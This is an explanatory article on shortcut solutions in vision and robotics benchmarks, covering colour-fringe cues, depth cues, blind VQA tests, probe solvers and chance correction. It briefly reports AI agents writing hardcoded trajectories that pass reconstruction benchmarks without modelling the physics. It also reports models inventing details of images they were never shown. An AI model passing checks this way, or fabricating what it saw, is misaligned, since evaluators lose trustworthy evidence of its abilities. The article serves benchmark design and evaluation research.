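# Shortcut solutions in vision benchmarks: detecting and preventing answers that bypass the intended reasoning

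## How a vision model can pass a test without the ability it measures

In computer vision, a shortcut solution is a way of reaching the accepted answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers compare vision models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images or videos with tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers have found shortcut solutions in benchmarks for answering questions about photographs, judging which of two objects is nearer, reading chest X-rays and rebuilding filmed scenes in 3D. Where one exists, a high score is weak evidence that a model sees or reasons as the designers intended. An early, well-documented case from 2015 involves a training exercise rather than a benchmark, but the logic is the same.

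### Colour fringes in the patch-position task

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network on unlabelled photographs. They cut a square patch from a photograph and a second patch from one of the eight positions around it, such as above or upper left, then trained the network to identify the second patch's position. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. This was a pretext task, meant to teach the network about the objects in the photographs. They reasoned that a network could hardly tell where a wheel belongs relative to a car door without learning something about cars, and that such knowledge would carry over to useful tasks such as finding objects in pictures.

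"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" trains a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same image. A line or texture that runs from one patch into the next can reveal the answer, so the method leaves a 48-pixel gap between patches 96 pixels wide and shifts each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. This was not enough for some images, because chromatic aberration from the camera lens also revealed where the patches were.

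A lens focuses different wavelengths of light slightly differently, an effect called chromatic aberration. In some cameras, this shrinks one colour channel, commonly green, toward the centre of the image by a small fraction ε relative to the other two. A point at displacement r from the centre in red and blue then sits at (1 − ε)r in green, so the green copy of every edge lies εr closer to the centre. This produces a thin fringe, green on one side of the edge and magenta (red plus blue) on the other. The direction of the fringe points to the centre of the image, and its width grows with distance from the centre. A single patch therefore contains a clue to where in the image it came from. If the network can infer a position r₁ for the first patch and r₂ for the second, the difference r₂ − r₁ gives the second patch's position relative to the first, and the network needs no knowledge of wheels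 or doors.

The first sign of this came when Doersch and colleagues searched for patches that the network treated as similar. Some of the matches came from the same position in their photographs and had nothing else in common. To test whether patches revealed their position, they trained a separate network to predict the absolute coordinates of a single patch. Its overall accuracy was poor, but on the best tenth of the images its root-mean-square error was .255, compared with .371 for always guessing the centre. Choosing the best tenth overstates the network's ability somewhat, since a few images will score well by luck. Stronger evidence is that the error on the best tenth rose to .321 when they removed the colour fringes.

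Their fix was to multiply every pixel by B = I − aᵀa/(aaᵀ), where a = (−1, 2, −1) is the green–magenta direction in red, green and blue. This removes the part of the pixel's colour that lies along that direction. Pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), magenta (1, 0, 1) becomes a lighter grey, and grey pixels stay the same. They also tried a cruder method that replaced two of the three colour channels, chosen at random, with faint noise. The two methods worked about equally well.

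Later pretext tasks also allowed shortcuts. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, list traces of image resizing, traces of compression, and watermarks, which reveal a picture's orientation. Researchers devised fixes by hand for most of these shortcuts. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), for instance, addresses colour fringes by blurring the colour in an image while leaving the brightness sharp. Minderer and colleagues also measured how much a shortcut can harm the features a network learns. They trained networks to detect the rotation of small images, then tested the learned features on object recognition. Accuracy was 81.8% after training on clean images, but fell to 17.8% when they planted a small arrow in each training image and to 19.3% when they added an artificial colour shift.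 A second network, trained to alter the images slightly to make the rotation task harder, removed much of the planted signal and brought accuracy back to 76.8% and 73.5% respectively.

### Terms

A benchmark's validation test decides whether an output counts as correct. It may be an answer key, a tolerance on a number, or a comparison between two rendered images. The intended solution is the way of reaching the answer that the designers want to measure. In the patch task, the validation test checked only the model's answer against the recorded position of the second patch. The intended solution was to recognise objects and their parts, but a model could also pass by reading the fringes, which was a shortcut solution.

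Definitions of a shortcut differ. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under other conditions. Minderer and colleagues define them by the task alone, as easily learned features that predict the label and let a network stop learning. Such features can still be useful for other tasks. A watermark and a dog's eyes can both reveal a photograph's orientation, but only the eyes help in recognising animals. A definition by ability, like the one at the head of this section, can be applied before anyone has seen a failure. However, it requires someone to specify the ability, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

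A parameter is a number used to make a scene, such as a camera height or an object's speed or bounciness. The structure of a scene is its parts and the rules linking them, which determine what would happen if something changed. In a video of a ball dropped on a table, the height of the drop is a parameter. The structure includes the fact that the table is solid and holds the ball up, and the consequence that the ball would fall to the floor if someone took the table away.

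### Three routes to an unearned pass

Some questions can be answered without the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about the height of a refrigerator, which a language model can answer from what it has read about kitchen appliances. Other questions can be answered from patterns in the benchmark itself. In the depth questions of CV-Bench, a widely used vision benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and a bookcase is in none of 42. A model that has learned this pattern can do well on those questions without the images, so designers run blind tests, in which the images are removed.

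Other items need the image, but only a simple property of it, called an image-level cue. The colour fringe is one such cue, and height in the frame is a more ordinary one. In a photograph taken at eye level, things standing farther away on the floor appear higher up, so a model can choose the higher object when asked which is farther. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions of EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark built on real-world images, and found that 80.9% agree with this rule while 10.7% contradict it. The rest were too close to call. A model that follows the rule will get most of these questions right but fail on scenes arranged the other way. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, rendered such scenes and tested eleven models. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, fell from 98.6% correct when the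 cues agreed with true depth to 7.4% when height in the frame contradicted it.

A model that uses a shortcut may still have the ability being tested. On the same kind of misleading scene, Zou and Marttinen could read the correct depth order from the internal states of another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in 99.0% of cases. The model's answers did not depend on this information, and only 42.8% of them were right.

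The remaining route is analytic inversion, working back from measurements in an image or video to the parameters that produced it, using a formula or a fitted curve. Suppose the test uses the falling ball again and asks for its bounciness, the ratio of its speed just after hitting the table to its speed just before. Speed at the table is proportional to the square root of height, so the bounciness is √(h₂/h₁), where h₁ is the height of the drop and h₂ the height of the rebound. A ball that falls 100 pixels and rebounds 64 has a bounciness of 0.8. These two on-screen measurements are enough if the camera views the scene squarely from the side, because the scale of the picture then cancels out. The formula doesn't cover what would happen if the table were tilted or missing.

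Whether fitting a scene's parameters is a shortcut depends on what the test is for. *SceneRuler* (2026), a method for measuring physical quantities in video, fits these parameters because they are the quantities it is meant to measure, so fitting them is the intended solution. It becomes a shortcut when test designers treat a correct number, or a video that looks right, as evidence that the model has understood the underlying structure.

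In *4DCodeBench*, Shen, Kovačič and colleagues (2026) had AI agents watch a video and write a program that rebuilds the scene and its motion in 3D. The rules let the agents produce the motion however they liked. Across 18 models, 67% of the solutions computed it as a closed-form function of time, and 256 of these contained ballistic formulas with gravity written in. Shen and colleagues say that trajectories set in advance can score well even if the physical mechanism remains undetermined. In *PhysCodeGym*, a similar benchmark with stricter rules, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) note that two balls with hardcoded paths may still seem to collide after someone switches off contact between them.

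"Analytic inversion" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for how a solver obtained a program's parameters. Shen and colleagues write of analytic motion and prescribed trajectories, and Shao and colleagues write of scripted or hardcoded trajectories, but these terms refer to the motion in the finished program. Analytic inversion and scripted motion often occur together, though an agent can also adjust a scripted path by eye until it looks right, without a formula for the parameters.

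### Why held-out data does not expose a shortcut

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to test a model on data it has not seen in training. Usually this means shuffling one collection and setting part of it aside, so that the training and test data come from the same distribution. This method is good at detecting a model that has memorised its training examples, but it does very little against shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy problem.

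Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network, with three fully connected layers, to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when they put the shapes in other places, its performance dropped to the level of random guessing. It had learned to tell stars from moons by their location instead of their shape.

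At least three rules solve the original problem: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the same answers on any picture made the same way as the training pictures, so they get the same score on a held-out set of any size. Their answers differ only on pictures that break the link between location and shape, or between size and shape. The link between location and shape can be hard to spot. If all four corners are equally common, stars appear on the left as often as on the right and at the top as often as at the bottom, so a designer who checked each direction separately would find nothing wrong.

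The training pictures also do not favour the rule that people would choose. *Shortcuts*, a plainer account of the work in The Gradient by three of the same authors, points out that location and shape are both valid solutions to the problem as set. Which one a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used location in this way. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for contrastive learning, a method that trains a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar codes to different images. Under simplifying assumptions, a network that discards a given feature altogether can reach the same lowest possible training loss as one that keeps it, so better optimisation alone will not remove the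 problem.

On the patch task, Doersch and colleagues' corrected network scored 39.5% on its training images and 40.3% on images it had never seen, which rules out much memorising. Comparing these scores would not have shown whether a network relied on the fringes left by lenses, because the held-out photographs were taken through lenses too.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading image-capable model in their comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model was released a year before the benchmark, so earlier exposure to the test questions is unlikely to explain the result. The model could score this well by using patterns in the wording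 and answers that the training and test questions shared.

### Generators and known parameters

Photographs rarely come with an exact record of what is where, so many benchmark designers make their images with a program called a procedural generator. It picks the parameters of a scene, often at random within set limits, builds the scene, renders a picture or a video, and works out the correct answer from the same parameters. Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel this way to separate height from distance. Each scene is a corridor seen straight down its length, with two objects on its inner surfaces. The generator places each object by its depth z and its angle θ around the corridor. It holds the depths fixed and moves each object through 16 angles, which gives 256 arrangements with the same correct answer. It also varies colours, shapes, sizes and lighting at random. For video, designers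 can use a physics simulator instead. The synthetic half of 4DCodeBench comes with the true geometry and motion for every frame.

Synthetic tests are attractive because their answers are exact, but a model may be able to work backwards from the picture to the answer. The generator computes both the picture, G(p), and the correct answer, A(p), from the same parameters p. A solver that can recover p from the picture therefore has the answer too, and G is often simple and the same for every item. For example, suppose a level camera has focal length f and sits at height h above the floor. An object standing on the floor at depth z touches the ground at a distance d = fh/z below the horizon in the picture, so z = fh/d. In holiday photographs, f and h differ from one picture to the next, so height in the frame gives only a rough ordering by depth. If a generator keeps the camera fixed, fh is a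 constant, and a solver can estimate it from a few items with known answers and then use the formula to calculate depth exactly.

Removing one cue may leave another that gives the answer. In SpatialTunnel, an object's height in the frame no longer tracks its depth, but perspective still draws objects toward the centre as they recede along the corridor. For an object on a known surface, depth can therefore still be calculated from distance to the centre. The models in the study do not appear to have done this. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a mean correctness score of .776 where height agreed with distance and .360 where it did not, while a solver using distance from the centre would have done equally well on both.

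A generator can also produce training items as easily as test items. Brown and colleagues observe that training data from the same generator has the same regularities as the test, so a model can learn the shortcut without training on any test questions.

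## Deciding which solutions should count as passing

A designer can call a solution a shortcut only after deciding what the benchmark should measure, and many benchmark papers are vague about this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark should measure. Where people disagree about a term such as "reasoning", the review suggests also stating what does not count, such as repeating memorised answers.

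Before making any images, the designer of a vision benchmark can write down what ability the score will be used to claim, what evidence a solver should need, and what tools it may use. The designer then lists the simplest solvers imaginable, each with a test that would distinguish it from the intended solution. The necessary evidence is easy to misjudge, because a task may not need what it seems to need. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that a visual reasoning task might not require feedback mechanisms, contrary to earlier suggestions.

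### A specification for one question

Take the question "How tall is the refrigerator in this image?", and suppose the designer wants it to test measurement.

| Entry | What the designer writes |
|---|---|
| Claimed ability | Measuring an object's real height from one photograph |
| Evidence a solver should need | The top and bottom edges of this refrigerator, and something that sets the scale, such as the camera's height or an object of known size |
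| Tools allowed | Measuring pixels and doing arithmetic, but not looking up the refrigerator's model |
| Cheap solver: recalls the usual height of refrigerators | Test: ask without the image, and include refrigerators of unusual height |
| Cheap solver: recognises the kind of refrigerator and recalls the usual height of that kind | Test: render the same design at several real sizes beside the same reference object |
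| Cheap solver: converts height in pixels directly to centimetres | Test: photograph one refrigerator from several distances |
| Cheap solver: learns a fixed camera height from items with known answers | Test: change the camera height between items, and state it each time |

Filling in the second row shows that the question can't be answered from the picture alone. Suppose a level camera sits at height h above the floor, and the refrigerator's base appears d pixels below the horizon. If the refrigerator is p pixels tall, its real height is H = hp/d, because its distance and the focal length cancel out. With h = 150 cm, d = 300 and p = 340, H is 170 cm. Without h, the picture gives only the ratio H/h, so a doll's house kitchen photographed from doll height would look the same as a real one. The designer therefore has to supply the camera height or put an object of known size in the scene.

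A loose validation test can also let shortcuts pass. Brown and colleagues give the height of standard refrigerators as around 150–180 cm. If the benchmark accepts any answer within 10% of the true height, a solver that always answers 165 cm will pass on every refrigerator in that range.

In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) measured objects in everyday scenes with a tape and asked 331 questions of this kind about them. ChatGPT 5.5 came within 10% of the correct answer on 36.9% of the questions without seeing the pictures. The best of twelve open-weight vision models reached 30.8% with the pictures, and one person judging from the pictures reached 39.3%. On a larger set of pictures, each centred on one of nine kinds of object, however, two of the three largest vision models beat the text-only answers.

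They also altered the pictures to see what the models relied on. Replacing the object in the question with a different one clearly lowered accuracy for eight of the twelve models, by up to 20.3 percentage points. Changing the object's size in the picture shifted the answers, but in no consistent direction, and bending the scene's straight lines with artificial lens distortion had little effect. This pattern looks most like that of a solver that recognises the object and recalls a typical size. However, Meivar and colleagues point out that removing a cue the model was using may change nothing if other cues support the same answer.

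### World knowledge and the effect-based definition

Brown and colleagues define a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the visual input redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding. The pattern's origin doesn't matter, so even accurate knowledge of the world, such as how tall refrigerators usually are, can count as a shortcut. If "lamp" is usually the right answer to questions about what is closer to the desk, a model can answer without looking, whether the pattern exists because lamps really do stand near desks or because of how someone sampled the scenes.

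The objection is that world knowledge is part of seeing. Yuille and Kersten (2006) point out in *Vision as Bayesian inference* that different objects can produce similar images, so an image alone is often not enough to determine what is in the scene. In one of their examples, a black bar partly covers a letter B. Fragments of a letter that happened to line up with the bar would produce the same image, but that alignment is unlikely, so the covered B is the better interpretation. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a scene W given an image I is proportional to P(I | W)P(W), where P(I | W) is how well the scene explains the image and P(W), the prior, is how likely the scene was to begin with. A benchmark that allowed no use of the prior would not test ordinary vision.

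The definition can still hold despite this objection, because it excludes questions that the prior can answer alone and allows questions that need both factors. In the refrigerator example, the benchmark would need enough short and tall refrigerators that a solver has to use the picture to adjust its answer away from 165 cm. Bean and colleagues add that if a benchmark requires world knowledge but is not supposed to measure it, designers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores.

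Brown and colleagues apply their criterion to single questions, which is awkward when a model can guess correctly from two options. The criterion makes more sense for a whole set of questions, and their Test-set Stress-Test does produce an overall figure by training a text-only model on part of the benchmark's own questions. The criterion also covers only non-visual shortcuts. A model that picks the higher object as the farther one has not judged depth, but it needs the image, so it would not count as using a shortcut.

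### Shortcut-solvable benchmarks

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a broader criterion. They studied benchmarks in which a policy, a program that chooses a robot's movements, receives camera images and usually a written instruction. They argue that a score is evidence of an ability only if every policy that reaches a comparable score has that ability. If even one policy reaches the score without the ability, the benchmark is shortcut-solvable.

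To look for an example, they built a probe solver with about 90 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the billions in many leading policies. It combined an image encoder with a small network that output movements, but had no component that could read text. On benchmarks that draw their instructions from a fixed public list, the probe used the task's number to look up a list of values learned for that task. These values started out random, so they carried no knowledge of language, and a robot controlled this way could not follow a new sentence.

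| Benchmark | Probe | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN (tasks completed out of 5, three versions) | 3.12, 3.24, 3.87 | 4.52, 4.78, 4.80 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (clean, randomised) | 60.4%, 59.4% | 95.8%, 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

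LIBERO, the most widely reported of the five in early 2026, is clearly shortcut-solvable if the claimed ability is understanding instructions. The probe's LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of it during training and reported whichever did best on the test, which LIBERO's rules allow because it has no separate validation set. Without that selection, the average over the four suites drops from 97.6% to 95.1%, which is still high. On CALVIN, the probe beat a widely cited large model in two of the benchmark's three versions but fell well short of the best results.

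The low scores in the last two rows come from somewhat different probes. For RoboCasa, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so the probe needed no lookup. SimplerEnv's standard training data does not use a small fixed list of instructions, so the probe received the instruction through a pretrained text encoder, and it failed completely. But a different simple method worked on SimplerEnv. Jiang and colleagues trained one 22-million-parameter policy for each of the four tasks, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in the simulator at almost exactly the test's starting positions. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, or 94.8%. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, dependence on the source of the training data. For a designer, it also means that one failed probe is weak evidence that no simple solution exists.

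A successful probe is weak evidence of how any other model got its score. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Passing it doesn't prove that someone can drive, but plenty of those who pass can. Their criterion is also strict, since a single contrived policy can violate it, whereas evidence normally comes in degrees. A score S supports an ability A to the extent that P(S | A) is larger than P(S | not A). The probe shows that P(S | not A) is not negligible, but its size depends on how many submitted models work like the probe.

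Only a test of a particular model can show whether it uses a shortcut. On SimplerEnv's block-stacking task, Jiang and colleagues reversed the instruction, asking for yellow on green instead of green on yellow. Success fell from 20.8% to 9.7% for a policy called CogACT-Base, but only from 59.7% to 53.1% for a stronger one, X-VLA, which could be chance. X-VLA's success fell further, to 31.3%, when the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. The benchmark uses one fixed camera for every trial, which makes a block's height and distance hard to separate, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that policies may treat every block as if it were on the table.

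The probe does guide a robot arm using camera images, so a LIBERO score can still be reasonable evidence that a policy can carry out the benchmark's particular tasks. This fits the account of construct validity that Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane later refined. As *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes it, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation, so one benchmark can be valid for a modest claim but not for an ambitious one.

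A solver can also fail a test despite having the ability it measures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping may only reflect poor motor control. Benchmarks can hide an ability in a similar way. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats, which can be difficult for models to produce. Whoever writes the specification should therefore also ask what might cause a capable solver to fail.

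### Does recovering the parameters count as understanding?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model recovers the numbers used to generate an image. Those in the inverse-graphics tradition consider this close to what seeing is. Yuille and Kersten describe the goal of vision as estimating the factors that generated the image. They propose a method called analysis by synthesis, in which the system uses simple features such as edges to guess what might be in the scene, then checks each guess by comparing what it would look like with the actual image.

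*IR3D-Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea under the name "understanding-by-creating". A model receives a computer-generated picture of three to ten simple solids, along with the camera settings. It has to list the position, shape, colour, size and material of every object, and the graphics program Blender renders a scene from this list. The benchmark compares the render with the original scene on measures such as the objects' outlines and spatial relations. Models from early 2025 were good at naming colours and materials but poor at placing objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro always produced the right number of objects and had the best score for spatial relations, 0.55 out of 1, but the overlap between its outlines and the true ones averaged only 0.11.

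One argument for such tests is that a whole scene is hard to fake. Geirhos makes a similar point about training in a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), *Visual General Intelligence*. He notes that a classifier can label a picture "cow" because it contains grass, but a model that has to generate the picture must get the cow right too. Recovered parameters can also answer questions beyond the original picture. For example, a program can use the correct positions and sizes of the solids to work out which ones would be hidden when viewed from the other side.

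Critics reply that parameters fitted to one view need not predict what happens when the scene changes. All the measures in IR3D-Bench compare the model's scene with the original, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model could predict what would happen if someone pushed a cylinder. In a simpler case, a pendulum making small swings, the sideways position follows x = A cos(ωt), and a solver can reproduce the video by fitting A and ω. A second solver might recover the same numbers and get the same score, but also use the relation ω = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the string. If the string were made four times as long, the second solver could predict that each swing would take twice as long. The first could not, because its curve does not include the string's length.

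*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026), a study of learning cause and effect from images, makes the related point that different causal structures can fit the same observations. Suppose a bell and a light at the end of a row of dominoes always go off together. Watching more runs won't show whether the bell triggers the light or the light triggers the bell, but disconnecting the bell could. The study also gives the other side some support, because predicting a changed scene often takes accurate parameters as well as the correct causal structure. Measurements with the wrong scale or offset can spoil a prediction even when the structure is correct.

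The two sides disagree less if understanding is always understanding of something in particular. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), understanding a property of a system requires an internal model that tracks the system and predicts that property accurately enough. By this standard, a solver that fits the pendulum's curve may understand when the pendulum will next reach the middle, but not how the string's length affects its motion. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI for the physical world, likewise treats reconstruction as a useful diagnostic but not proof of understanding, and recommends tests for which the competing explanations predict measurably different outcomes. For scenes written as programs, these include the intervention tests that Shao and colleagues use.

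Seeing may not require recovering scene parameters. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, written by scientists from both camps, contrasts the inverse-graphics view with the view that the visual system filters the incoming signal directly into whatever is useful for behaviour. If the second view is right, a model could see well but be bad at listing coordinates.

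Working back to hidden numbers can be the skill under test, as it is in SceneRuler. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 30 kinds of task in which a generator alters or constructs an image and the solver must recover an exact quantity, such as how many pixels part of a photograph has shifted. The solver's only tool is a Python interpreter. The tolerance is typically two pixels in an image 512 pixels wide, and the generators discard any item that a person could guess by eye. The solver is meant to calculate the quantity from the image, so guessing by eye would be the shortcut.

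GPT-5.6-luna scored 25.0% when it reasoned in words alone and 43.0% with the interpreter. Yang and colleagues say that a strong model can usually name the right procedure but cannot carry it out in words, a distinction close to Firestone's between competence and performance. The score rose to 66.6% when the model could also use written instructions it had developed by studying its own failures on separate practice items from the same generators. Yang and colleagues allowed this practice because they wanted to measure that kind of improvement, but a designer testing how a model handles an unfamiliar visual problem would have to forbid it.

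## Checking whether questions can be answered without the image

The first test in the refrigerator specification was to ask the question without the picture. Researchers have run blind tests like this since the early datasets for visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it. For a thorough check, the designer first runs existing models with parts of each item removed, then trains a probe solver on the test set's text to find patterns that models not trained on it would miss.

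### Early blind tests

*VQA* (2015) introduced a dataset of questions about photographs. It reported that a model given only the questions was right 48.76% of the time, while one given only the photographs scored 28.13%, which was worse than answering "yes" to everything.

General knowledge explains only part of a score like this. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) tested models on a smaller dataset called DAQUAR. The best question-only model scored 17.15%, not far below the 19.43% of the best model with images, while people who answered without the images scored 7.86%. People could use common sense, but the model had also trained on DAQUAR's questions and answers, so it could learn which answers were common in the dataset.

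Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, looked for answers that were correct unusually often in the VQA dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting with "How many". For questions starting with "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%, partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs and tended to ask about things that were there.

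A blind solver can still succeed when all answers are equally common across the dataset. Suppose half of all answers are "yes", but every question about clocks has the answer "yes" and every question about standing men has the answer "no". A blind solver could answer them all correctly. Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced P(A | Q), the distribution of answers A for a given question Q. They showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. As a result, most questions in the new dataset, VQA v2, come as matched pairs.

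The balancing was incomplete because workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, such as the colour of a banana, and for about 9% the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. A question-only model's accuracy fell from 48.21% on the original dataset to 43.01% on VQA v2. Such a model has to give the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it would score about 50% on perfectly balanced yes/no questions. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, found that a question-only model still scored 67.95% on the yes/no questions in VQA v2, compared with 79.05% in the original.

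The training and test questions in VQA v2 also had similar answers, so a model could still score higher by learning which answers were common in training. To prevent this, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. The rearranged data is called VQA-CP (for "changing priors"). A question-only model scored 20.16% on the version built from the original dataset and 15.95% on the version built from VQA v2. Models that used the images also did much worse on the rearranged data. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 59.71% on VQA v2 but 36.33% on its rearranged version.

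VQA-CP detects models that rely on the common answers in their training data, but a solver that can't see the image could still answer many of its test questions. If a type of yes/no question appears in both sets, the training set should contain only one answer and the test set only the other. A solver designed to exploit this could always give the opposite of the training answer. Designers therefore have to look for patterns in the test set itself, whatever the training data contains.

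### Four input conditions

The usual blind test removes only the image. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran models on multiple-choice questions under four conditions, which also show whether a model needs the question text.

| Condition | Image | Question | Options | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full item | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model can do the task by some means |
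| Text only | No | Yes | Yes | The wording or general knowledge gives answers away |
| Image and options | Yes | No | Yes | The correct option often matches the most obvious thing in the picture |
| Options only | No | No | Yes | The correct option stands out from the others |

One question in SEED-Bench, a general vision benchmark, asks which object in the image has a green blanket on its back: a bicycle, a car, a horse or a building. The horse is the only sensible choice even without the image. It is also the obvious choice from the image and options alone, because the picture mostly shows mounted horses. A better question from the same benchmark asks for the colour of the chair next to the blue couch. The room contains furniture in several colours, so answering requires both the question, to know where to look, and the image, to see the colour.

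For a whole benchmark, the designer can compare average accuracy across the conditions. Suppose each question has four options, so chance is 25%, and a model scores 30% with only the options, 45% with the question and options, 35% with the image and options, and 80% with all three. The model gains 5 points over chance from the options alone and another 15 when the question is added. Having both the question and the image adds 35 points to the better of the two partial scores, and this gain is the best evidence that the benchmark tests both together.

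The comparison is much less reliable for single items. Zhang and colleagues had people answer 3,000 items from three benchmarks with either the image or the question missing, then labelled each item by which evidence was enough to answer it. Labels based on simple differences in the models' scores matched the human labels only 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random labels. A statistical model that accounted for each AI model's ability and the estimated information in each item raised this to 61.3%.

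The human labels are noisy too. Evidence counted as enough if at least three of five people answered correctly, but five people guessing at random would reach that threshold about 10% of the time with four options, and half the time with two, as in some of the science questions.

### Wording the blind prompt

Zhang and colleagues told the models in the text-only condition that no image was available. There is evidence that telling models this makes a benchmark look less vulnerable to shortcuts than it is.

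Asadi and colleagues, whose text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions, compared two ways of running a blind test on GPT-5.1. In what they call mirage mode, they sent the usual prompt without the image. In guess mode, they also told the model that the image had been removed and that it should make a best guess. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions in 30 subjects, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for 5, and tied for 2.

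They suggest that a model acting as though it has an image uses hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess, although they did not examine the model's internal workings. The instruction to guess might also just make the model more cautious. Either way, a designer can run the blind test with and without that instruction and report the higher score. The prompt should otherwise match the one used for the question with its image, since small changes can affect the score. For example, Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on two medical and biological benchmarks rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

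Mirage mode works because many models don't object to a missing image. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and the leading models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a number plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave one and added that it was from Texas. A model's written explanation is therefore poor evidence that it used an image. But some models decline to answer, and Zhang and colleagues counted any reply without a valid option as wrong. Reporting refusals separately would show whether a low blind score came from difficult questions or from refusals.

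Some software requires an image, so the designer has to replace the original with something else. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes tests with blank images, wrong images from the same domain and images from unrelated domains. A blank image is the closest substitute for no image. A wrong image is less suitable for checking a benchmark, because a model given the wrong X-ray, for example, may answer incorrectly even if the question's wording alone would have been enough to answer correctly.

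### Correcting for chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise a blind test by dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and call the result the mirage score. Four leading models averaged 70–80% across six benchmarks, and averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. The researchers conclude that text alone is enough to answer most of the questions accurately.

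The ratio of blind accuracy to accuracy with images exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% with images and 35% without them on questions with four options, the ratio is 35/60, or 58%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with the images and 10 points above without them. Therefore 10/35, or 29%, of its advantage over guessing remains without the images. In general, the share that remains is (b − c)/(s − c), where b is blind accuracy, s is accuracy with images and c is chance.

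The distortion is larger on yes/no questions, such as those Asadi and colleagues used from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them, scoring about 50%, has a ratio of 71%, even though its accuracy without images is due entirely to chance.

Asadi and colleagues also found that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy that images provided. This comparison has the same weakness, because accuracy without images includes correct guesses. On the 1,730 four-option questions in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images (829 correct) and 76.0% with them. Guessing would score 25%, so the text added 22.9 points and the images added 28.1. The finding holds up better on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and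 61.5% with them, so the text added 23.8 points to the 20% expected from guessing, and the images added 17.7.

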